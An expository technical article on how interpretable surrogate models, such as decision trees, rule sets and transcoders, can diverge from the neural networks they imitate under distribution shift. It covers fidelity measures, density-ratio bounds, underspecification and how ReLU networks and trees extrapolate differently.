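# Divergence of interpretable surrogates from original networks under distribution shift

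## Surrogate models and how their agreement with a network is measured

A surrogate model is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. Here the complicated model is a trained neural network, called the source network and written $f$. It is a function that uses thousands or billions of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a patient's record, a loan application or a passage of text, into an output. Inspecting every weight reveals almost nothing about why the network produced a given output. An interpretable surrogate, written $g$, takes the same inputs and matches the outputs of $f$ as closely as possible, but it has a form that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. Surrogates often agree with their source networks on nearly every input their makers try but disagree on other inputs, such as records from another hospital or loan applications from people richer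 than any in the original data.

The reasons for building a surrogate have changed little since Craven and Shavlik (1995) set them out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Designers and users are unlikely to trust a system unless they understand how it reaches its decisions, and a readable model may reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. A readable model trained directly on the data may predict less well than a network, as decision trees did on all four of their datasets. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, wanted surrogates for debugging, because a data scientist can find faults in a model by reading one tree instead of checking a separate explanation for every prediction. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, also describes surrogates as an understandable proxy for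 an opaque system.

An explanation taken from a surrogate describes the surrogate, and it applies to the network only as far as the surrogate is faithful to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about language models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further and argues that a surrogate that agrees with its network 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, so people should use an interpretable model from the start when the stakes are high.

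### Fitting a surrogate

Suppose an analyst runs several thousand past loan applications through a network that scores them, and records the outputs. She uses these outputs as labels, instead of what actually happened to the loans. She fits a small model to the pairs $(x, f(x))$ of application and network output, holding some applications out, and reports how well the small model agrees with the network on those. She needs to be able to run the network but not to look inside it.

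The fitting distribution $P$ is the distribution from which her applications come. In most studies the held-out inputs come from it too. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the procedure as a minimisation, which in the notation used here is

$$g = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(h(x), f(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a family of readable models and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the two outputs move apart. In practice the analyst replaces the expectation with an average over her sample. Some methods add inputs of their own making to the sample, as Craven and Shavlik's early tree-growing algorithm, Trepan, already did.

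Surrogate families differ in what $\mathcal{G}$ contains. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A tiny tree for the loan network might first refuse applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, then refuse any others whose income is below 20,000, and approve the rest.

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, such as "if income exceeds 60,000, approve" and "if debt exceeds 50% of income, refuse". Some applicants satisfy both rules and some satisfy neither, so the model also needs a way to break ties and a default answer. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) breaks ties in favour of the rule that agrees with the network more often. Its default is the label the network most often gives to training inputs that no rule covers.

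A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. For example, a score might be 2, plus 0.05 for every thousand of income, minus 3 times the ratio of debt to income. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, $g(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, so the contribution of income can rise steeply up to 40,000 and then level off. Tan, Caruana and colleagues fit such curves to a network's outputs by least squares in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018). An analyst can add terms for pairs of features, $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, but they make the model somewhat harder to read.

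A small tree could not imitate a network that writes text, so for language models researchers build replacement models instead. A replacement model keeps part of the original network and swaps the rest for more readable components trained to imitate the parts they replace. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position in the text separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse model that reproduces a layer's output from its input, with only a few of its many features active at once. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations at a single point in the network. On a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the researchers could then trace how features for the first letters of the words led to the acronym's ending, "DAG".

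### Fidelity

The standard measure of success is fidelity: how closely $g$ matches the outputs of $f$ on inputs from a stated distribution. For a classifier, it is the probability that the two give the same label,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_P(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g(x) = f(x)\}\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. The share of held-out inputs on which they agree gives an estimate of it. When the outputs are numbers, exact agreement almost never happens, and a common measure is R squared between the two models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines it for linear surrogates as

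$$R^2_P(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x \sim P}(f(x))}$$

A surrogate scores 1 if it matches the network's outputs exactly, 0 if it does no better than always returning the network's average output, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

Published agreement scores can be very high. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for clinical models that it could only query. These surrogates reached a mean R squared of 0.976 on the test inputs, compared with 0.959 for a human analyst's surrogate. The average gap between surrogate and model was 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points for a patient whose predicted risk is near 50%.

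Both formulas can mislead. If the loan network refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that simply refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95%. For this reason Bastani and colleagues score two-class tasks with F1, which combines how many of the positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive calls are right. R squared depends on the variance of the network's outputs as well as on the surrogate's error. A mean squared gap of 1 gives a score of 0.9 where the outputs have a variance of 10, but only 0.5 where they have a variance of 2. R squared can therefore fall on a new set of inputs because the network's outputs vary less there, even if the mean squared gap is unchanged, so the gap itself is worth checking too.

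The subscript $P$ matters because agreement depends on the inputs used to measure it. A linear model that cannot follow the whole of a curved decision boundary may closely follow a short stretch of it, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates, so the same family of models can score badly over the full input space and well in a small region. The mix of inputs also matters. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study how far an open language model can stand in for a closed one. Their stand-ins are not interpretable surrogates in the present sense, but the measurement is of the same kind, and their notation for it includes the evaluation data. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the squared correlation between the log-odds of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66, but it was only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer.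 Much of the pooled agreement came from both models distinguishing questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no".

For replacement models, the usual counterpart of classifier fidelity is the share of prompts on which the replacement and the source network have the same most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). This measures the whole model, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes it from reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder reproduces the output of one layer. Ameisen and colleagues report a match on 50% of a varied set of prompts, after removing those that the source network got wrong or that were easy for it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for the replacement of a much smaller model on its own task prompts. The networks, transcoders and prompts all differ, so these figures cannot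 be used to rank the two methods.

Researchers have no common protocol for choosing the inputs on which to measure agreement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but still describes the field as lacking standard evaluation procedures.

### Error and disagreement

Fidelity leaves the truth out of account, which makes it easy to confuse with accuracy. Three quantities are in play: the error of $f$ on the task, the error of $g$ on the task, and the disagreement between $f$ and $g$. Craven and Shavlik measured all of them for a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients. The network was right on 84.5% of test cases, the tree extracted from it was right on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. If the task has two classes, disease or no disease, the models can disagree only where exactly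 one of them is wrong, and the percentages then correspond to these counts of patients:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 243 | 13 |
| **Network wrong** | 5 | 42 |

The network makes 47 errors (15.5%) and the tree makes 55 (18.2%), but they disagree on only 18 patients (5.9%). On 42 patients the tree repeats the network's mistake, and these cases rightly count towards fidelity because the tree has correctly reproduced the network's output. On 5 patients the tree is right and the network is wrong, which raises the tree's accuracy but lowers its fidelity.

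Accuracy and fidelity are not interchangeable measures. On a dataset of DNA sequences in the same study, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of cases because many of their errors fell on different sequences. Eshbaugh found the opposite pattern in predicting medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R squared of 0.92, but its R squared against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

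Engineers who train a small network to copy a large one, a practice called knowledge distillation, can tolerate disagreement between the two because they mostly want the small network to be accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), small networks often gave very different predictions from the large ones they copied, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly, and in some settings this disagreement helped them generalise better. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that a language model's agreement with the model it copies is only weakly linked to its performance on the task. But when someone uses a surrogate to understand a network, disagreement is a failure regardless of its effect on accuracy.

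### How the inputs can change

A shifted distribution $Q$ is an input distribution, different from $P$, that the surrogate is later used on. The source network does not change, so the target $f(x)$ for any input $x$ is the same under $P$ and $Q$, and only the frequency of the inputs differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For a surrogate of a fixed network, it holds by construction until someone retrains the network. In ordinary prediction it is an assumption that may well fail, since the relation between symptoms and disease, for example, can differ between hospitals.

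Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, sort distribution shifts into three kinds. They studied errors against true labels, but their categories need little change to apply to a surrogate's agreement with a network.

Correlations between features can change. Suppose nearly all high earners in the past applications own their homes, and the lender then expands into a city where high earners rent. Income and home ownership each take the same values as before, but in new combinations.

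A group $A$ that is rare under $P$ can also be much more common under $Q$. Suppose self-employed applicants make up 2% of $P$, and the surrogate agrees with the network on half of them and on 97% of everyone else. Fidelity on $P$ is then 96%. If the lender introduces a product for which half the applicants are self-employed, and agreement within each group stays the same, fidelity drops to 73.5%.

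Finally, a shift can produce inputs that have no probability under $P$. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it places probability, and prediction on inputs outside the support of $P$ is extrapolation. An obvious example is an applicant who earns ten times the highest income in the data. A less obvious one is a 22-year-old with an income of 190,000, when the data contain many 22-year-olds and many such incomes but never the two together. Because support depends on the features jointly, a change in correlations can push inputs outside it even if each feature stays within its old range. A finite sample doesn't show exactly where the support ends, so in practice "outside" means far from any input the analyst has seen.

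Outside the laboratory, these shifts tend to occur together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of wildlife cameras, where a new site brings both unfamiliar backgrounds and a different mix of animals. Across more than 100,000 trained models, they found that combined shifts usually hurt accuracy more than single ones, though the effect of a hard shift tends to outweigh that of an easier one occurring with it. They measured accuracy against true labels, so their results don't show whether disagreement between a surrogate and its network follows the same pattern.

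The loan analyst has a fidelity score measured on $P$, but her colleagues will consult the surrogate about applicants from $Q$. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that the minimisation that produced the surrogate guarantees a good approximation only under $P$. She needs to know how well, if at all, the score on $P$ predicts the surrogate's fidelity on $Q$.

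## Why agreement on the training distribution does not settle behaviour elsewhere

On its own, the analyst's score on $P$ puts no limit on how often the surrogate and the network disagree on $Q$. The fitting objective is an average over $P$, so each part of the input space counts only in proportion to how often $P$ produces inputs there. Take any region $A$, such as applicants over 80. Writing $\ell$ for $\ell(g(x), f(x))$, the average splits into

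$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] = P(A)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell \mid x \in A] + \big(1-P(A)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell \mid x \notin A]$$

If $P$ never produces an applicant over 80, the first term disappears, and changing the surrogate's predictions for that group would not affect its fidelity score. If the group makes up 0.5% of $P$, the surrogate can disagree with the network on every applicant in it and lose only half a percentage point of fidelity. A tight size limit makes such errors more likely, because an algorithm restricted to ten leaves can usually remove more disagreement by refining its predictions for some larger group.

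The surrogate still returns an answer for an 82-year-old, and it looks like any other answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts fidelity on a finite set of points with a much stricter standard, which requires $g(x) = f(x)$ at every input in the domain of interest. A held-out score measures only fidelity on a finite set of points.

### Two features that always move together

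Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example in which perfect fidelity does not show which feature the network uses. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are perfectly correlated in the data and, for simplicity, scaled so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant. The network approves an applicant if $x_2 \geq 0$, and the surrogate approves if $x_1 \geq 0$. They agree on every input from $P$, so testing them on more inputs from $P$ cannot distinguish them.

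If the features become independent, with each equally likely to be positive or negative, the four combinations of signs are equally common. The models agree only on the two where the signs match, so fidelity falls from 100% to 50%, the same as random guessing. If the correlation reverses, so that $x_1 = -x_2$, the models almost never agree.

Agreement falls even if the features remain partly correlated. If they are normally distributed around zero with correlation $\rho$, the probability of agreement is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 95.5% at $\rho = 0.99$, 85.6% at $\rho = 0.9$ and 66.7% at $\rho = 0.5$.

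The surrogate in the example is one of infinitely many that fit perfectly. Any rule of the form "approve if $a x_1 + b x_2 \geq 0$" matches the network on all of $P$ as long as $a + b$ is positive. On independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, the fidelity of these rules ranges from 100% down to almost 25%. The data give the analyst no grounds for choosing between them, a problem known as underdetermination.

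### How far disagreement can grow

The score on $P$ does carry some information if $Q$ is not too different. Let $D$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the two distributions, and let $M$ be the largest value of the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Then

$$Q(D) = \int_D q(x)\,dx = \int_D \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx \;\leq\; M \cdot P(D)$$

If the models disagree on 1% of applicants under $P$, and no kind of applicant is more than three times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, they disagree on at most 3% of applicants under $Q$.

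This is a limiting case of a result by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*. They also show that their general bound is almost tight by constructing a bad shift, which multiplies the probability of every input in $D$ by some factor $r$ and scales down everything else so that the total remains 1. The largest density ratio is then $r$, and disagreement is exactly $r$ times what it was. The simple bound therefore cannot be improved without knowing something about where the disagreements lie.

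The bound soon becomes useless as the density ratio $q/p$ grows. With 1% disagreement on $P$, a ratio of 100 gives a limit of 100%, which holds for any two models. Where $Q$ extends outside the support of $P$, $p$ is zero and $q$ is not, so the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no information, however closely the models agree on $P$. This happens with the two correlated features. All of $P$ lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and independent features almost never fall on that line, so disagreement can rise from zero to one half.

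The ratio can be unbounded even when the two distributions cover the same inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean moves from 0 to 1. The ratio is $e^{x - 1/2}$, which is about 12 at $x = 3$, about 90 at $x = 5$, and keeps growing with $x$. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes unbounded ratios as quite common.

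For such cases Mansour and colleagues have a version that uses an average of the ratio instead of its maximum:

$$Q(D) \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] P(D)}$$

For the two normal distributions the average ratio is $e$, so 1% disagreement on $P$ allows at most 16% on $Q$. The true worst case is 9%, which occurs when the disagreements all lie in the top 1% of $P$, above $x = 2.33$. If nine independent features each move by one standard deviation, however, the combined effect equals a move of three standard deviations in a single feature, and the worst case rises to 75%.

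These are worst cases, and disagreement can fall if $Q$ concentrates on inputs where the models already agree. The analyst cannot tell from the score alone which will happen.

### Rare groups and missed regions

The worst case does not require an exotic shift. Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity of 99%, and half of its disagreements come from people who moved to the country in the past year. They make up 0.5% of applicants, and the surrogate is wrong about the network's decision on all of them. The lender then signs an agreement with an employer that recruits abroad, and recent arrivals become 30% of applicants. If agreement within each group stays the same, total disagreement rises from 1% to

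$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times \frac{0.005}{0.995} \approx 0.304$$

or about 30%. The density ratio inside the group is 60, so the bound would have allowed 60%. The actual figure is about half of that because half of the original disagreements lay outside the group, where inputs became less common.

The analyst would probably not have found the problem with a held-out test. She would expect five recent arrivals among 1,000 test applicants, and if the surrogate disagreed with the network on all five, measured fidelity would fall by half a percentage point. A score of 99% on 1,000 inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from noise. She would notice it if she scored recent arrivals separately, but she would have reason to do that only if she already suspected that the surrogate failed on them.

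With a rarer region, the test may contain no examples at all. If a region has a mass of 0.1% under $P$, the probability that 1,000 independent test inputs all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a region has a 0.1% probability under the training distribution, an evaluator needs about 3,000 test inputs from that distribution to have a 95% chance of seeing even one from the region. Estimating the surrogate's fidelity there from 100 examples takes about 100,000 test inputs. If the region is outside the distribution's support, no number of test inputs drawn from the distribution is enough.

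A perfect test result has the same weakness. If the models agree on all 1,000 test inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident only that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of $P$. A shift that makes the inputs they disagree on 100 times as common would raise a disagreement rate of 0.3% to 30%.

### Underspecification

A closely related problem arises in models that learn from true labels. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model it returns may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights.

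The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $T$ a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/T$, so the early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 30% in the second. They also found pairs of settings whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

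A second case, from genetics, resembles the example of the correlated features. People inherit many genetic variants together, so geneticists predicting a trait often cluster highly correlated variants and keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. They performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people outside the mostly British training population. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in choosing a predictor for the other group.

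They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and all scored close to 76% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet test images, or 24.5% counting only the kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual positions and settings. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51%. Some of the increase arises because the networks were right only about 26% of the time there, and two networks that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. None of the networks was trained to imitate another, so these figures don't measure how closely a surrogate matches its original. They do show how much models can disagree under a distribution shift even when only the random seed differed in training.

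Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, quantify underspecification, roughly as the fraction of a model class, by volume, whose models have low error on training and validation data but differ in their predictions on shifted data. To find such models, they train several at once and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input. Three of their models for answering questions about pictures gave the same answers on most training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. They conclude that performance on the training distribution cannot identify the best model for shifted data without additional assumptions.

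The argument carries over to surrogates if the network's output takes the place of the true label. A high score on $P$ narrows the candidates to a set of surrogates that fit well, and the fitting algorithm returns one of them for reasons that may have nothing to do with $Q$. The analyst can partly check how much this matters. For any two surrogates $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$Q(g_1 \neq g_2) \leq Q(g_1 \neq f) + Q(g_2 \neq f)$$

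because wherever the surrogates give different answers, at least one of them differs from the network. If she fits two trees that both reach 99% on $P$, and they disagree with each other on 40% of $Q$, then at least one of them disagrees with the network on 20% of $Q$ or more. Agreement between the trees would prove much less, since two trees grown by the same algorithm may both have picked $x_1$ when the network uses $x_2$.

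### What querying the network changes

The analyst has a large advantage over someone who learns from true labels, because running the source network gives its output for any input it accepts. An epidemiologist in the first weeks of an outbreak, by contrast, cannot look up the height of the peak. In the example of the correlated features, one well-chosen query is enough to reveal the difference between the network and the surrogate, since at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ the network refuses and the surrogate approves.

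For the same reason, the analyst does not need a density ratio if she already has a sample of inputs from $Q$. In ordinary prediction, researchers such as Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio to reweight old labelled data so that it resembles the new population, for which they have no labels. The analyst can run both models on the new inputs and count how often they agree.

Surrogates therefore diverge from their networks for reasons other than missing labels. One is the analyst's choice of inputs on which to run the network. Another is the surrogate's form, which may prevent it from matching the network on both $P$ and $Q$, whatever data she uses. In practice, the network's owner may also restrict access, queries may be expensive, and often nobody knows in advance what $Q$ will be.

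More queries do not guarantee a close match either, because the fitting algorithm can also fail. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* separates these causes by training networks to copy others of identical design, so the copy's form cannot be the obstacle. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, enough extra images brought agreement on test data above 99%. For a larger network on a harder set of photographs, adding synthetic images helped, but test agreement stayed below 80%. With 50,000 synthetic images, the copy matched the original on only 95% of the images used to train it. A copy that started close enough to the original's final weights reached nearly 100% agreement on its training data, which shows that a matching solution existed but ordinary training had failed to find it.

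In the same study, test agreement also depended on the choice of extra inputs, and it fell when they were random noise or images unlike the original data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that copies with the same design as the original never fully agreed with it. A small tree is limited by its form, in addition to any such difficulty in fitting.

### Whether a simpler model should generalise better

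A natural objection is that simple models overfit less, so a readable surrogate ought to hold up well on new inputs. There is a sound result behind this. Suppose the family $\mathcal{G}$ contains a finite number $|\mathcal{G}|$ of models, and the analyst fits on $n$ independent inputs from $P$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the family satisfies

$$P(g \neq f) \leq \hat{P}(g \neq f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{G}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

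where $\hat{P}$ is the share of disagreements among the fitting inputs. With 10,000 inputs and $\delta$ of 5%, the last term is about 3 percentage points for a family of a million trees and 11 for a family of $10^{100}$. A simpler family does give a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee concerns new inputs from $P$. To extend it to $Q$, the analyst still has to multiply by the density ratio.

The objection also has experimental support. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network on a simulation of the universe to predict how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter. They then extracted a short formula from it. In one test they held back the 20% of clumps with the most excess matter and used only the rest for training and fitting. The average errors against the simulation were:

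| | Clumps used for fitting | Clumps held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| **Formula** | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar clumps but much more accurate on the denser, held-back ones. It predicted the simulation impressively well there but imitated the network poorly. On the held-back clumps, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892, so by the triangle inequality their outputs must differ by at least $0.142 - 0.0892 \approx 0.053$ on average, more than half the formula's own error. Some of that gap may come from a later step, in which the researchers refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs.

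In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained a network on a single path of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, then replaced the network's central part with short equations fitted to that part's outputs. The original network predicted the training path best, but the version with equations had a substantially lower average error over 200 paths from new starting points. The researchers suspect that the network had overfitted to its one path. If so, the equations did better because they failed to reproduce what the network had learned.

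A surrogate classifier can exceed its network's accuracy by at most the rate at which the two disagree. So a surrogate that is 15 points more accurate than the network on $Q$ must differ from it on at least 15% of $Q$.

A surrogate that is more accurate than the network after a shift can do harm when people use it to judge the network. In the example of the correlated features, Lakkaraju and colleagues let the true outcome depend on $x_1$, the feature the surrogate uses. Once the features become independent, the surrogate is always right and the network is right half the time. A person who took the surrogate as a description of the network would approve the network for a population where it performs no better than chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that people often consult explanations to make such decisions, for instance about whether a model will work at another hospital.

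A surrogate's simplicity helps it imitate a network beyond $P$ only if the network follows a similarly simple rule there. Some networks may, especially if their designers built in the structure of the problem, but accurate predictions are not enough to show it. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, predicted the motion of planets accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation. The force law implied by their predictions changed from one sample to another, so Newton's law would have been a poor surrogate for the transformers, although it is simple and correct for the planets.

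## How trees and rules extrapolate compared with ReLU networks

A decision tree's output stops changing with a feature once the feature passes the tree's last threshold for it, while the output of many networks keeps changing. Far from the fitting data, the gap between their outputs therefore depends mostly on the form of each model, and a closer fit on the data does little to reduce it.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

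In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a total $z$, then returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. As long as no unit's total changes sign, every step is a linear formula, so the whole network is one too. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula in each.

Scaling up an input traces a ray away from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the ray eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them. After the last crossing, the output is $a + bt$, where $t$ is the distance along the ray. The result holds for any number of layers, and for networks with convolutional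 or residual layers. It does not establish where the last crossing lies, which could be just past the data or far beyond it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a result about how soon the line straightens. They consider a ReLU network with two layers of weights, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights on a particular scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as a simpler method, kernel regression, which is easier to analyse. For any direction $v$ there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$,

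$$\left|\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\epsilon$$

The slope therefore approaches its final value at a rate of $O(1/t)$, so the bound on the remaining error is ten times smaller at ten times the distance. A rough calculation shows why. If a unit's weights and constant are random draws from the same normal distribution, the chance that it will switch on or off somewhere beyond distance $t$ is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$, which is about 3% at $t = 10$ and 0.3% at $t = 100$.

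Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also measured how straight their outputs were. They trained networks with two or four layers on simple curved functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network they picked 5,000 random directions, started at the edge of the training data and fitted a straight line to about 100 outputs along each direction. More than 96% of the R squared values were above 0.99. (Their main text has "always", but the detailed results in the appendix give the 96% figure.)

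A straight line can fit a network's output over a stretch of inputs with an R squared of 0.99 even when the output bends noticeably, such as when its slope rises from 1 to 1.5 halfway along. A surrogate that kept the initial slope would miss a fifth of the network's total change over that stretch.

### Why a tree levels off

Standard algorithms put a tree's thresholds midway between neighbouring samples in the fitting data, as Numata and Tanaka (2020) explain in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*. If the highest income threshold in a loan tree is 180,000, an applicant who earns 200,000 and one who earns 2 million get the same prediction, provided their other features match. In a tree that predicts a number, each leaf usually holds the average of the network's outputs on the fitting inputs that reached it, so the tree cannot return a value outside the range of outputs it was fitted to.

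Along a ray, once the tree has passed its last threshold and the network its last crossing, the tree returns a constant $c$ and the gap is

$$|f(tv) - g(tv)| = |a + bt - c|$$

The gap between the tree and the network grows in proportion to distance unless the network's slope $b$ is zero. Combining many trees does not help, because a sum or average of constants is still a constant. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (März and Rasul, 2024) describes the same limit in boosted trees, which add up many small trees. Standard versions of these models forecast poorly beyond the range of their training data, as may happen when a shop launches a new campaign and expects record sales.

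A small network with one input shows the size of the effect:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$$

Consider a ReLU network with one input $x$, whose output is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 3$, then falls with slope $-1$. Suppose the surrogate is a tree fitted to inputs spread evenly over $[0, 4]$, with eight leaves of width 0.5 that each return the network's average output over their interval. On $[0, 4]$, the tree's error never exceeds 0.25, and the R squared between tree and network is 0.97. The last leaf covers 3.5 to 4 and returns 2.25, so the tree also outputs 2.25 for every larger $x$.

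| $x$ | Network | Tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | −4 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | −14 | 2.25 | 16.25 |

On inputs spread evenly from 4 to 10, R squared falls to −3.5. On the left, where the network's slope is zero, the gap stays at 0.25 no matter how far out the input is.

Ten times as many leaves would cut the largest error on $[0, 4]$ to 0.025. At $x = 10$, however, the larger tree would return 2.025, and the gap would shrink only from 6.25 to 6.025. The new leaves all lie between 0 and 4, because that is where the data are. (Fitting the tree over a wider range would help, at a cost in leaves.)

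Suppose a positive output means "approve". The tree and the network agree on every positive input up to 4, so measured fidelity is 100%. The network's output becomes negative at $x = 6$ while the tree's stays positive, so they disagree on every input above 6. If the outputs are log-odds, then at $x = 10$ the network gives a 2% probability of approval and the tree gives 90%.

Along a ray, a two-class network's label eventually stops changing, because the sign of $a + bt$ is constant for large $t$. The tree's label also stops changing, so far enough out the two models either always agree or always disagree. Hein and colleagues show that a ReLU classifier's confidence in its chosen class approaches 100% along almost every ray, so even where the models disagree far out, the network's confidence is almost always near 100%.

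These statements concern inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Percentages and test scores also have limits, so the gap at the end of their possible range matters more than the eventual slope.

### Networks that level off too

Whether a network extrapolates in a straight line depends on its activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that a ReLU network of any fixed depth approaches a straight line along each direction, while a network with the S-shaped activation tanh approaches a constant. They note that the argument extends to activations that behave like ReLU for large inputs, such as Swish and Leaky ReLU. Their theorem covers deep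 networks, unlike Xu and colleagues' theorem, but gives no rate of convergence.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only ReLU, and that it concerns what gradient descent converges to in an idealised regime, not what a network's architecture can represent. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ on inputs from −3 to 3, using several activations. Although GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, is flat on one side, the GELU network grew without limit in both directions, with final slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, because some of its units grew to the left and others to the right. Across a range of widths, 14 of 15 GELU networks did the same.

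A network of sigmoid units, which are also S-shaped, did level off, but at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The function's value at the edge of the data is 9, so a tree fitted to this network over the same interval would return at most about 9 outside it. Far from the data, the tree and the network would both be flat but differ by 11 or more.

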